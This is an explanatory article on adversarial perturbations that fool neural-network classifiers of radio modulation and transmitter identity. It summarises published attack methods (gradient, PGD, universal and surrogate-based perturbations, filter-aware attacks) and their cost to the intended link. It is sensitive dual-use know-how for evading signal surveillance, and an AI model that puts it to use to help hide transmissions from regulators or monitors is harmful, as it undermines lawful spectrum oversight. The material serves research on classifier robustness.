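# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning classifiers of radio signals and transmitters

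## How machines sort intercepted radio signals, and how they can be fooled

An adversarial attack on a radio classifier is a small, calculated change to a signal that makes the classifier mislabel it. The label may be the signal's modulation (how the radio wave varies to carry information), the type of device that sent it, or the individual transmitter. Armed forces, intelligence services and spectrum regulators want to identify signals without the senders' cooperation, and they increasingly use neural networks to do this. Image-recognition networks are known to mislabel pictures after changes too slight for a person to notice. Since 2018 researchers have studied how far radio classifiers share this weakness, given that the altered signal usually has to travel through the air and its intended receiver must still be able to decode the message.

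### Radio waves as pairs of numbers

A transmitter sends a carrier, a steady wave at one frequency, and puts information on it by altering its strength (amplitude), its position in the cycle (phase) or its frequency. The receiver needs only the alterations. It multiplies the incoming wave by two reference waves a quarter of a cycle apart and keeps two numbers at each instant, the in-phase value I and the quadrature value Q. These pairs are IQ samples. PySDR's *IQ Sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook on software-defined radio (radio whose waveform software produces and processes), gives the identity behind the method:

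$$I\cos(2\pi ft)+Q\sin(2\pi ft)=A\cos(2\pi ft-\phi),\qquad A=\sqrt{I^2+Q^2},\quad \phi=\arctan(Q/I)$$

Each sample is a dot on a graph with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis. The dot's distance from the origin is the wave's amplitude, and its angle is the phase. The pair (0.7, −0.4), for instance, stands for a wave of amplitude 0.81 with its phase shifted by about 30 degrees.

A classifier often gets only 128 samples of a signal, which a receiver taking two million samples a second collects in 64 microseconds. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) ran most of their tests on a network whose entire input was 128 IQ samples, or 256 numbers.

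Digital transmitters send symbols, each carrying one or more bits, and engineers draw the possible symbols as dots in a diagram called a constellation. BPSK (binary phase-shift keying) has two dots, one to the right of the centre and one equally far to the left, and each symbol carries one bit. QPSK has four dots, evenly spaced around a circle. QAM16 has sixteen, in a four-by-four grid; its symbols differ in amplitude as well as phase and carry four bits each. PySDR's *Digital Modulation* points out that carrying these extra bits puts the dots closer together, so the receiver needs a much cleaner signal to tell them apart.

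The intended receiver is already set to the transmitter's constellation. It synchronizes with the incoming symbols and reads each one as the nearest dot. Noise scatters the received symbols around each dot, and when a symbol lands closer to a neighbouring dot than to its own, the receiver gets bits wrong. The bit error rate (BER) is the share of bits it gets wrong.

An eavesdropper has a harder job because it does not know the constellation, and the channel (everything that happens to a signal between transmitter and receiver, such as loss, reflections, fading and noise) has rotated the plotted points by an unknown angle. It also usually has several samples per symbol, eight in the Flowers experiments, so most of the samples record the signal while it is changing from one symbol to the next. A modulation classifier is a program, here usually a neural network, that identifies the modulation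 from these samples.

### Noise and decibels

Radio engineers compare two powers in decibels (dB), defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. A ratio of 2 is about 3 dB, a ratio of 10 is 10 dB, a ratio of 100 is 20 dB, and a ratio of one tenth is −10 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels. The useful measure for attacks is the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, define as the power of the added perturbation divided by the power of the original signal. Flowers and colleagues use the inverse ratio, so their 10 dB is a PSR of −10 dB.

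If a signal has power 1, an SNR of 10 dB means noise of power 0.1, as PySDR's *Noise and Random Variables* shows, and a PSR of −10 dB means a perturbation of power 0.1, the same as the noise. Adding the SNR and the PSR gives the perturbation's power relative to the noise in decibels. At an SNR of 20 dB, the same perturbation is ten times as strong as the noise, and at 0 dB it is a tenth as strong. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, a perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB still has about 32 per cent of the signal's amplitude.

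SNR figures from different papers are not always comparable. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machine learning on radio signals, shows two signals that both have an SNR of 0 dB, though one has many more samples per symbol. A receiver, or a network that has learned to act like a filter, can average out much of the noise in the signal with more samples per symbol.

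### From antenna to analyst

According to Flowers and colleagues, an eavesdropper detects a signal in the spectrum, isolates it in time and frequency, then classifies its modulation. In intelligence work, the eavesdropper then usually identifies the transmitter and passes the result on.

The simplest way to detect a signal is to look for power above the background noise. This works for strong signals but fails for some others, such as spread-spectrum signals, whose power is spread so thinly across frequencies that it lies below the noise. The detection threshold also has to suit the surroundings, because one that is too low starts a recording at every noise spike and one that is too high misses the signal.

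Next the receiver estimates the signal's centre frequency and width, filters out neighbouring signals and keeps only the stretch of time in which the signal is present. These estimates are inexact, so the signal reaches the classifier slightly off frequency and starting at an arbitrary point within a symbol. To account for this, Flowers and colleagues added frequency errors of up to 1 per cent of the sample rate to some of their training data. The same errors hinder an attacker, because the classifier never receives exactly the samples for which the attacker calculated the perturbation.

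The next step is to identify the modulation. ITU's *Technical identification of digital signals* (2015), a recommendation that the United Nations telecommunications agency wrote for civilian regulators and replaced with a 2017 edition, says a recording of less than a second is usually enough. The software divides the recording into blocks and gives an estimate for each. In ITU's worked example, the first 61 of 114 blocks come out as noise or bare carrier because the recording began before the signal did. A single wrong block therefore need not determine the overall result, though systems differ in how they combine their blocks.

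The ITU's procedure first compares the signal's outward features (centre frequency, bandwidth, spectral shape and duration) with a database of licences. If everything fits, the regulator can often stop there. The next steps are to examine the modulation and symbol rate, look for matches with known waveforms, and finally demodulate the signal, which recovers the bits and confirms the identification. An interception service has no licence entry for a hostile radio, but it can use the same outward features, and a weak perturbation inside the signal's own band would leave most of them unchanged.

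Transmitter identification, also called specific emitter identification or radio fingerprinting, is the task of determining which particular radio sent a signal. The signal and its labels then go to a demodulator, a database or a person. Where intercepts far outnumber analysts, the labels are used for triage, the automated sorting of signals into those an analyst should see first, later or never. A wrong label can mean that no analyst sees the signal.

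### Why neural networks took over

The older way to name a modulation is to work out how probable the received samples would be under each candidate. Suppose the receiver has one sample per symbol, the candidate constellation has $M$ dots, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of I and Q. If $d_{nm}$ is the distance on the drawing from sample $n$ to dot $m$, the likelihood is

$$L=\prod_{n}\Big[\frac{g(d_{n1})+g(d_{n2})+\dots+g(d_{nM})}{M}\Big],\qquad g(d)=\frac{e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}}{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

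Each term is large when a sample lies near some dot of the candidate constellation, and the candidate with the largest product is chosen. No method does better if the receiver knows the channel, but an eavesdropper seldom does. *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews the workarounds and their drawbacks. Averaging over every possible signal strength and rotation takes a lot of computation. Using whichever values fit best takes less, but it is biased. Four of QAM16's sixteen dots form a QPSK square, so a QAM16 grid of freely adjustable size fits a QPSK signal as well as QPSK itself does.

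A second family of methods reduces the signal to a few statistics that differ between modulations, and passes these to a simple classifier. One such system used three features drawn from the signal's instantaneous amplitude, phase and frequency, and classified more than 96 per cent of signals correctly at an SNR of 15 dB. But experts have to choose and tune the features by hand, and *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason the field moved towards features learned from data. *Modulation Consistency-based Contrastive Learning for Self-Supervised Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) adds that hand-built methods get worse at low SNR and under fading, and that neural networks working directly on IQ samples generally do better.

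Networks need many labelled examples, and sources disagree about how easy these are to get. In their signal-recognition survey, Zhang and colleagues count the easy availability of large datasets as an advantage of radio, while the contrastive-learning paper describes such datasets as costly and often unavailable when the senders do not cooperate. Both can be right, because software can generate any number of artificial signals with the same equations a real transmitter uses, but correctly labelled recordings of somebody else's radios are harder to get. Wong and colleagues found that simulated data is the most common kind in the field.

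### Telling one transmitter from another

No two transmitters are quite alike, even two of the same model from the same production line. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences to three parts of the transmitter, and the constellation drawing shows the effect of each.

The oscillator, which generates the carrier, runs slightly off its nominal frequency, so the whole drawing rotates slowly. Its jitter also smears the dots along arcs. The mixer, which combines I and Q with the carrier, introduces mismatches between the two. A difference in gain stretches QAM16's square grid into a rectangle, and an error in the quarter-cycle spacing skews it. When the power amplifier is driven hard, its output stops rising in proportion to its input, so the outermost dots are slightly rotated and slightly too close to the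 center. *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026) traces device fingerprints to the same three components.

These flaws do not disturb communication, because they are tiny and ordinary receivers correct for them. A fingerprinting network uses them to identify the transmitter. Experts find it very hard to define statistics that capture such faint and entangled differences, so learned features helped even more in fingerprinting than in modulation classification.

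The fingerprint does not arrive clean, however. The fingerprinting survey by Zhang and colleagues writes the received signal as

$$y=\mathcal{R}\big(h*\mathcal{F}_k(x)\big)+n$$

where $\mathcal{F}_k$ stands for the flaws of transmitter $k$, $h$ for the channel, $\mathcal{R}$ for the receiver's own flaws and $n$ for noise. Move the transmitter across the room, or swap the receiver, and $y$ changes while the transmitter stays the same. Temperature matters too. In a seven-month study that the survey reports, a device's frequency offset shifted quickly as it warmed up after being switched on, although its average held fairly steady, and the survey advises removing the offset before the network sees the signal. Quality counts in the other direction: Wong and colleagues note that military transmitters, with better components, are often harder to fingerprint than cheap connected gadgets.

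### How a perturbation differs from noise

Training a network means adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until a measure of its errors, the loss, is small across many labelled examples. An attacker instead leaves the weights fixed and calculates a small signal, the perturbation, that increases the loss when added to the input.

An adversarial perturbation does more damage than noise of equal power, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the classifier's confidence in the right label were a weighted sum of its 256 input numbers, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. Noise nudges each number up or down at random, so most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically changes by about as much as 16 nudges would change it (the square root of 256). An adversarial perturbation with nudges of the same size moves every number in the direction that lowers the sum, so the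 effects of all 256 add up. Noise would need 24 dB more power to change the sum as much.

The measured gap is smaller in real networks, which are not weighted sums. Flowers and colleagues used a simple one-step method to push the accuracy of a classifier of eleven modulations below random guessing at a PSR of −10 dB. Ordinary random (Gaussian) noise had to be about 8 dB stronger, or six times the power, to do the same. The researchers had complete knowledge of the network and added the perturbation directly to its input, so this is close to the best an attacker could do with that method.

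Attacks on image classifiers are usually limited to perturbations that people cannot see. People do not look at radio waves in that way, so Flowers and colleagues use the bit error rate at the intended receiver instead. This separates the attack from jamming, which aims to stop the message. How large a perturbation the message can tolerate depends on the modulation. In a BPSK signal of power 1, each constellation point lies a distance of 1 from the boundary beyond which the receiver reads a different bit. A perturbation at −10 dB moves the point by about 0.32, so most bits survive. In QAM16 at the same power, the nearest boundary is only 0.32 away. This calculation ignores the receiver's filtering, which alters the exact figures, but QAM16 clearly tolerates less perturbation than BPSK.

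### Three places to add it

In most of this research, the "attacker" is a transmitter trying to keep its signal from being recognised, and the victim is the eavesdropper. Flowers and colleagues, all at Virginia Tech, say they take no side between the two. Their threat model groups attacks by where the perturbation enters.

With direct access, the attacker adds the perturbation inside the eavesdropper's own processing, just before the classifier. The channel and the receiver have already altered the signal by then, so the attacker can calculate the perturbation for the exact samples that reach the classifier. The intended receiver is unaffected because nothing extra is transmitted. However, the attacker must first break into the eavesdropper's equipment, and an intruder with that much access would probably have simpler ways to falsify a label. These experiments are useful because they show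 how fragile a classifier is in the worst case.

A transmitter can instead add the perturbation to its own signal before sending it, which the Virginia Tech authors call "self protect". The signal and perturbation stay perfectly aligned, but both are now subject to noise, frequency error and any other distortion on the way to the eavesdropper. The friendly receiver also gets the perturbation. Because the transmitter's total power is fixed, any power used for the perturbation is unavailable for the message.

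The remaining possibility is a separate transmitter that sends only the perturbation, which combines with the signal at the eavesdropper's antenna. Flowers and colleagues call this approach "cover" but did not test it. One such transmitter could protect several small radios that have no power to spare, and with a directional antenna it could target the eavesdropper and largely miss the friendly receiver. But it is not synchronized with the signal it covers, so the perturbation has to work at any time offset. The perturbation also reaches the eavesdropper through a different channel from the signal.

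### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the classifier completely, including its weights, while a black-box attacker has no knowledge of its design, weights or training data. Researchers label the cases in between differently. Flowers and colleagues describe an earlier attack as black-box although the attacker had the whole training dataset and lacked only the network's design and weights. Ma and colleagues would call that attack grey-box, because they reserve "black-box" for an attacker who has neither the data nor the model. A "black-box" success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

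An attacker without access to the real classifier trains a surrogate model, calculates the perturbation against it, and relies on the two networks sharing weaknesses. They often do, and Wong and colleagues report that the attack usually loses only a little effectiveness. To attack transmitter identification, the attacker may also need surrogate devices, which are other radios of the same type from which to record training signals. A universal perturbation is a single fixed perturbation that works on many different signals, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the next signal will be or calculate a new perturbation each time.

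An untargeted attack aims to produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Targeted attacks on modulation classifiers are harder, and how much harder depends on the pair of modulations. Wong and colleagues report that disguising one digital modulation as a similar one takes less power than disguising it as an analogue broadcast. The success of untargeted attacks is easy to overrate. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels QAM16 as the similar but denser QAM64, though an analyst might hardly care about that error. Ma and colleagues also count an untargeted attack as successful whenever the label differs from the true one, so if a classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time without any attack, the attack's measured success rate starts at 10 per cent.

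### Digital, simulated, over the air

In a digital attack, the experimenter adds the perturbation to stored data without transmitting it. In a simulated-channel attack, a program also applies noise, frequency errors or fading to the perturbed signal before the classifier receives it. An attack is over the air only if a real transmitter sends the perturbation and a real antenna receives it.

Published papers use the term "over-the-air" more loosely. Flowers and colleagues present their self-protect results as over-the-air attacks, but they simulated the channel in GNU Radio, a free signal-processing program, which added white noise and frequency offsets. Readers could also mistake the Ma experiments for over-the-air attacks, because a real receiver recorded the signals from ten commercial LoRa transmitters (LoRa is a low-power, long-range standard for sensors). However, the team added the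 perturbations afterwards, at the classifier's input, and says it chose this digital setting as the worst case for the victim. An attack sent through a cable between transmitter and receiver is not over-the-air either, because the cable does not expose the perturbation to the reflections and interference of open space.

The distinction matters because each stage of real equipment can spoil a carefully calculated perturbation. A receiver's filters remove any part of it that falls outside the signal's band, amplifiers distort it, and the converter that turns voltages into numbers rounds it. Reflections add delayed copies, and other people's signals interfere. Wong and colleagues judged in 2020 that the channel would force attackers using methods borrowed from image recognition to increase the perturbation's power until it damaged the message it was meant to protect, though they expected attackers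 to find better methods.

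## Perturbations fed straight into a modulation classifier

The first experiments on modulation classifiers added the perturbation directly to stored IQ samples, bypassing all of this equipment. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) began this line of work. It introduced the perturbation-to-signal ratio, which later papers still use, along with the same dataset and variants of its attacks.

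### The dataset and the network

RML2016.10a is a public collection of 220,000 short signals that Timothy O'Shea and Nathan West generated with GNU Radio in 2016. It covers eleven modulations at twenty SNR levels, from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB, with 1,000 signals for each combination. Eight of the modulations are digital, including BPSK, QPSK, QAM16 and QAM64. The other three are wideband FM and two forms of AM, all analogue. Each signal consists of 128 IQ pairs.

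The software that generated the dataset's signals also simulated a channel, with noise, fading, and errors in carrier frequency and sampling rate (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*). Sadeghi and Larsson added their perturbations afterwards, so the perturbations did not pass through the simulated channel.

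The classifier, VT-CNN2, is a small convolutional network whose code is public. Its two convolutional layers slide short filters along the signal, each of which responds to a particular local pattern. Two fully connected layers then combine these responses into a score for each of the eleven modulations. Half of the signals were used for training and half for testing.

### Following the gradient

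To find a perturbation that raises the loss, an attacker uses the gradient. Let $x$ be the 256 input numbers, $y$ the right label and $L(x,y)$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is a list of 256 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding input number increases. For a small perturbation $r$,

$$L(x+r,y)\approx L(x,y)+r^{T}\nabla_x L(x,y)$$

The last term multiplies each element of the perturbation by the matching element of the gradient and adds up the products. If the perturbation's total energy is fixed at $\varepsilon^2$, this sum is largest when the perturbation points in the same direction as the gradient:

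$$r=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x,y)\rVert_2}$$

This is the fast gradient method. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label instead takes the gradient of the loss for that label and moves the signal in the opposite direction to reduce that loss.

The better-known fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from image recognition. It limits the change to each individual number and leaves the total energy to follow from that:

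$$r=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

FGSM moves every input number up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$. In the simplified case of the previous section, where all 256 weights had the same size, the two methods give the same perturbation. FGSM adds a power of $2\varepsilon^2$ to each IQ pair, so for a signal of power 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 means a PSR of −17 dB. Many papers report only $\varepsilon$, which a reader cannot convert to a PSR without knowing the signal's power.

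Both methods calculate the gradient once, at the original signal, and it becomes a worse guide as the signal moves away from that point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ brings the perturbation back within its limit whenever a step exceeds it. It trims any change larger than $\varepsilon$ if the limit applies to each number, or scales the whole perturbation down if the limit applies to total power. PGD needs more computation than FGSM, but it usually causes the classifier to mislabel more signals at the same perturbation strength.

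### The smallest perturbation that works

The fast gradient method always uses its full power allowance, even when a fraction of it would be enough. Sadeghi and Larsson's algorithm instead looks for the least power that will fool the network on each signal. For each modulation, it calculates the direction that most quickly makes that label fit better, then finds the necessary strength by bisection. It starts with the range from zero to the maximum allowed strength and tries the midpoint. If the network still gives the right label, the algorithm keeps the upper half of the range; otherwise it keeps the lower half. Ten halvings narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. The algorithm then picks the wrong label that needed the least power.

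The search may not find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Bisection is reliable only if a label, once changed, stays changed as the perturbation grows, which is not guaranteed. The search also tries only one direction per label, set by a single gradient, so a smaller perturbation may exist in another direction. If anything, the network is more fragile than the experiment shows.

Sadeghi and Larsson tested the attack at three SNR levels, and at each one the network mislabelled every signal once the perturbation was about as strong as the noise. At an SNR of 10 dB, that is a PSR of −10 dB. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced accuracy considerably.

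They propose calling a perturbation practically imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise. This definition works well for strong signals, but at an SNR of −10 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise has ten times the power of the signal. The algorithm also picks the wrong label that needs the smallest perturbation, which will often be a similar modulation, and the paper does not report how many of the errors were this minor.

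### One perturbation for many signals

This attack works only if the attacker knows the exact samples that will reach the classifier, can align the perturbation with them, and has the network's weights. Sadeghi and Larsson considered all three requirements unrealistic and tried to do without them.

To avoid needing the exact samples, they looked for a universal perturbation. They took $N$ signals, calculated the gradient for each, and scaled it to length 1, which leaves only its direction $n_i$. They then stacked these directions as the rows of a matrix and took its first principal component, the single direction that best summarises the rows:

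$$v_1=\underset{\lVert v\rVert_2=1}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(n_i^{T}v\big)^2,\qquad r=p_{\max}\,v_1$$

The product $n_i^T v$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the sum is large when $v$ lies close to the lines of many gradients. The perturbation is this direction multiplied by the allowed strength $p_{\max}$.

This reasoning has a gap, because squaring removes the sign. A signal whose gradient points directly away from $v_1$ counts as much as one whose gradient points along it, although the perturbation should at first make the former easier to classify. For the same reason, $v_1$ and $-v_1$ score equally well, and the published algorithm gives no rule for choosing between them. The method can succeed only if most gradients also agree in sign, or if moving a signal against its gradient causes errors too.

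At a PSR of −10 dB, one fixed perturbation cut VT-CNN2's accuracy by about half, far more than Gaussian noise of the same power did. The new method also did better than an older one from image recognition, which repeatedly calculates a separate perturbation for each of the $N$ signals. With 50 signals at an SNR of 10 dB, the older method took 20.5 seconds at a PSR of −10 dB and 30.5 seconds at −20 dB, while the new one took 0.3 seconds at every PSR. The small number of signals matters more than the speed, because an attacker has to calculate a universal perturbation only once for a given classifier.

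Universal perturbations are less effective, however, than perturbations calculated for each signal. For signals at an SNR of 10 dB, the individually calculated perturbations had caused complete failure at the same PSR of −10 dB.

### Without the weights or the timing

Sadeghi and Larsson calculated the universal perturbation on a surrogate model so that the attack wouldn't require VT-CNN2's weights. The surrogate was a fully connected network with five hidden layers, without VT-CNN2's sliding filters. They then removed the need for timing by shifting the perturbation by a random number of samples and moving any samples pushed past the end back to the beginning. The shifted perturbation from the surrogate did nearly as much damage as the unshifted one calculated on VT-CNN2.

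If a transmitter repeats a 128-sample pattern without pause, any 128 consecutive samples contain the whole pattern, shifted in this way, so the attacker would not need to know when the eavesdropper starts recording. The paper does not explain why shifting weakens the attack so little, but a likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. The test covered only whole-sample shifts, whereas a real second transmitter would also be misaligned by fractions of a sample.

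Sadeghi and Larsson call this a black-box attack, but it is grey-box in Ma and colleagues' terms, because the paper uses only one dataset, which means the surrogate was trained on the same kind of signals as the target classifier. The result shows that two very different networks trained on the same data share weaknesses, but not that an attacker could build a useful surrogate for a classifier trained on an intelligence service's private recordings.

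A surrogate can also learn from the victim's own answers. In Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification*, the attacker submits signals to the classifier as an ordinary user would, stores the labels that come back, and trains a fully connected surrogate on them. The experiment used a tenth of the test signals in RML2016.10a for this purpose. The attacker then applies the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack to the surrogate. C&W treats the problem as a trade-off, minimising

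$$\lVert r\rVert_2^2+c\,g(x+r)$$

where $g$ is a penalty that stays high until the label changes, and $c$ sets how much that matters compared with keeping the perturbation small. It is slower than FGSM but usually finds weaker perturbations.

Usama and colleagues fed the signals that had fooled the surrogate to two other classifiers, a convolutional network and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads the samples in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. They report a 60 per cent drop in performance for both. This large effect extends the finding to a second type of network, but the paper gives no PSR, so the drop might reflect a perturbation far stronger than those of Sadeghi and Larsson. The attack also depends on the classifier's labels, which an eavesdropper does not send back to the radios it monitors. To get them, an opponent would need an informant, a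 break-in or a copy of the same commercial product.

Later research on transfer has used a wider range of surrogates but has not settled how well transfer works against a modern classifier. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) trained eleven surrogate architectures and combined each with five attacks, including PGD, C&W and the universal perturbation described above. A classifier trained on clean signals mislabelled 79.6 per cent of the attacked test signals. Random guessing among the seven modulations would be wrong 85.7 per cent of the time. However, the classifier was trained on RML2016.10a, while the test signals came from a later dataset with harder channel conditions. The study did not test that classifier on unattacked signals from the later dataset, so it is impossible to say how much of the error the perturbations caused.

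### Newer networks under the same test

VT-CNN2 is small and dates from 2016, so current classifiers might not fail in the same way. The closest comparison is in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025), which used the same dataset at an SNR of 10 dB. A transformer cuts the signal into short pieces and learns how much weight each piece should give to every other. The attacker had full knowledge of the network. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise, a PSR of −10 dB, PGD succeeded almost every time against both the undefended transformer and three defended systems. At the same power, the one-step gradient method succeeded against these four systems in 58 to 73 per cent of cases. Testing with the one-step method alone would therefore have greatly overstated their robustness.

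Many newer classifiers also receive longer recordings, typically 1,024 IQ pairs instead of 128. The extra data helps against random noise, but the weighted sum from the previous section suggests that it doesn't help against an adversarial perturbation. With eight times as many samples, the evidence for the right label grows eightfold, while the effect of random noise grows only by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. An adversarial perturbation at the same PSR pushes every sample in the harmful direction, so its effect also grows eightfold.

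Real networks are more complicated, but they were no safer in experiments with longer recordings. In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) attacked ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers, trained to distinguish 26 modulations using 1,024 IQ pairs per signal. The signals had an SNR of 18 dB and the perturbations a PSR of −20 dB, so each perturbation was slightly weaker than the noise. FGSM changed the labels of 92 per cent of the signals that the network had labelled correctly, and PGD changed the labels of 98 per cent.

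A similar network was also vulnerable on an even easier task. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, trained it to distinguish only six types of signal, with very little noise. It labelled all of the clean signals correctly, but under PGD with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, its accuracy fell to about 33 per cent, where guessing would give 17 per cent. They do not state the signals' power, but if it was 1, the PSR was at most −17 dB.

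Other recent papers report the undefended network's results less directly. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a network already hardened by training on PGD examples. It chose among 24 modulations and labelled about 64 per cent of clean signals correctly. Accuracy fell to 32 per cent under C&W and to 30 per cent under DeepFool, another attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. An unhardened version is unlikely to have done better. Dong and colleagues used a network with convolutional and LSTM layers, and their defence raised its accuracy by about 51 per cent under a repeated version of FGSM. If that means percentage points, the undefended network was right at most 49 per cent of the time.

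Fragility under the digital test appears in convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, with short and long recordings, and at perturbation powers between a tenth and a hundredth of the signal's. There is much less evidence on whether it depends on the signals used. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues got a similar result on a second dataset, which includes fading and bursts of noise, but that dataset is also simulated, as are the signals that Wen and colleagues and Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic used. A classifier trained on recordings of real transmitters could be more fragile or less.

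### What a filter removes

These attacks also bypass the filter that an ordinary receiver applies before classification. Wen and colleagues measured the filter's effect on signals that occupied 135 kHz of the 200 kHz the receiver recorded. The perturbations from FGSM, PGD, C&W and a fourth published method covered the whole 200 kHz. Filtering out everything beyond the signal's 135 kHz reduced the attacks' success rate from between 92 and 98 per cent to between 41 and 45 per cent.

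The filter had removed only 25 to 31 per cent of the perturbations' power, which seems too little to explain such a fall. The part outside the signal's band probably had an effect out of proportion to its power. A plausible reason is that clean signals have little power there, so training does little to make a network robust to changes at those frequencies.

The filter gave little protection against an attacker who expected it. Wen and colleagues modified PGD by filtering the gradient at every step, which keeps the perturbation inside the signal's band. They also restricted the perturbation to the stretches of the signal that most influenced the classifier's decision. The modified attack fooled the network 93 per cent of the time without the filter and 90 per cent with it. Across four filter designs and three bandwidths, the rate was 88 to 90 per cent. The attacker had the classifier's weights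 but did not need to know the eavesdropper's exact filter, because any filter that preserves the signal must let through the signal's band, and a transmitter knows its own bandwidth.

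## Transmitters that alter their own signal and must still be understood

Wen and colleagues did not report how their in-band perturbation would affect the intended receiver. That receiver must also pass the signal's band, so any perturbation that gets through the eavesdropper's filter reaches it too. A transmitter that perturbs its own signal to evade the eavesdropper therefore causes bit errors at the intended receiver, or must use more power or a lower data rate to avoid them. Flowers and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulation.

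### From step size to power

The first task is to find the FGSM step $\varepsilon$ that gives a chosen PSR. Flowers and colleagues scale the signal so that its average energy per symbol is 1. FGSM adds an energy of $2\varepsilon^2$ to each sample, so with $s$ samples per symbol the perturbation's energy per symbol is $2s\varepsilon^2$. Because the signal's own energy is 1, this is already the ratio of the two:

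$$2s\varepsilon^2=10^{\mathrm{PSR}/10},\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{10^{\mathrm{PSR}/10}}{2s}}$$

For a PSR of −10 dB and eight samples per symbol, the step is $\sqrt{0.1/16}$, or about 0.079. If the researchers had set the power of each sample to 1, the same perturbation would have had a step of 0.224.

A step of 0.079 is much larger than the 0.007 in the best-known image example, where a network mislabels a photograph of a panda, but that network takes at least 196,608 numbers as input, compared with 256 here. To test whether input size matters, Flowers and colleagues trained three copies of their network on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples and added perturbations directly to the input. With almost no perturbation, the network with the longest input was the most accurate. The 256-sample network overtook it once the PSR rose above −55 dB, and above −15 dB the ranking was reversed, with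 the 128-sample network the most accurate.

### The price for each modulation

For the self-protect tests, a GNU Radio program modulated random bits at eight samples per symbol and split the signal into 128-sample stretches. It calculated a perturbation for each stretch using full knowledge of the classifier, joined the perturbations end to end and added them to the signal. Simulated noise was then added, and the result went to both the classifier and an ordinary receiver, which filtered it, took one sample per symbol and decoded the bits. The receiver had perfect timing and did not correct for the perturbation.

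The table below extends the earlier comparison of BPSK and QAM16 to other constellations, including 8PSK (eight dots around a circle) and QAM64 (an eight-by-eight grid). It gives the distance from a dot to the nearest point where the receiver would read a different symbol, for a symbol energy of 1. The last column is the PSR at which an average perturbation could push a symbol that far. This is a worst case, because the receiver's filter removes part of the perturbation and the rest does not always point towards the boundary.

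| Modulation | Bits per symbol | Distance to boundary | PSR that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1 | 1.00 | 0 dB |
| QPSK | 2 | 0.71 | −3 dB |
| 8PSK | 3 | 0.38 | −8 dB |
| QAM16 | 4 | 0.32 | −10 dB |
| QAM64 | 6 | 0.15 | −16 dB |

In simulation, with a perturbation at 40 per cent of the signal's power (a PSR of −4 dB), the classifier recognised about 0 per cent of BPSK signals, and the BER was not visibly affected. This held only above an SNR of 15 dB. A perturbation of this size can move a symbol nearly two thirds of the way to the receiver's decision boundary, which leaves less room for noise.

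At lower SNR, the transmitter needs extra power to compensate for the perturbation. Flowers and colleagues compared perturbed signals with an unperturbed BPSK link at an SNR of 10 dB. With a perturbation at −8 dB, the transmitter needed about 2 dB more power (1.6 times as much) to keep the same BER. An eavesdropper with good reception would then mislabel the signal nearly every time, but one with an SNR of 10 dB would still be right 20 per cent of the time. Reducing that figure to zero took a perturbation at −4 dB and about 4 dB of extra power. For QPSK, about 4 dB of extra power brought recognition below 20 per cent, but not to zero. Extra power also makes the signal easier to detect, which these figures do not take into account.

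8PSK already had bit errors at a PSR of −8 dB without noise, as the table suggests. To push its recognition below 20 per cent, the sender would need error correction, unless the eavesdropper already had poor reception. QAM16 fared worst, with about 16 per cent of bits wrong at a PSR of −4 dB and about 25 per cent at 0 dB, even without noise. At these strengths, the classifier recognised perturbed QAM16 more often than plain QAM16 in noise with the same BER, so the sender would have done better to turn down the power or point the antenna away from the eavesdropper. Weaker perturbations worked on QAM16, but mainly at high SNR.

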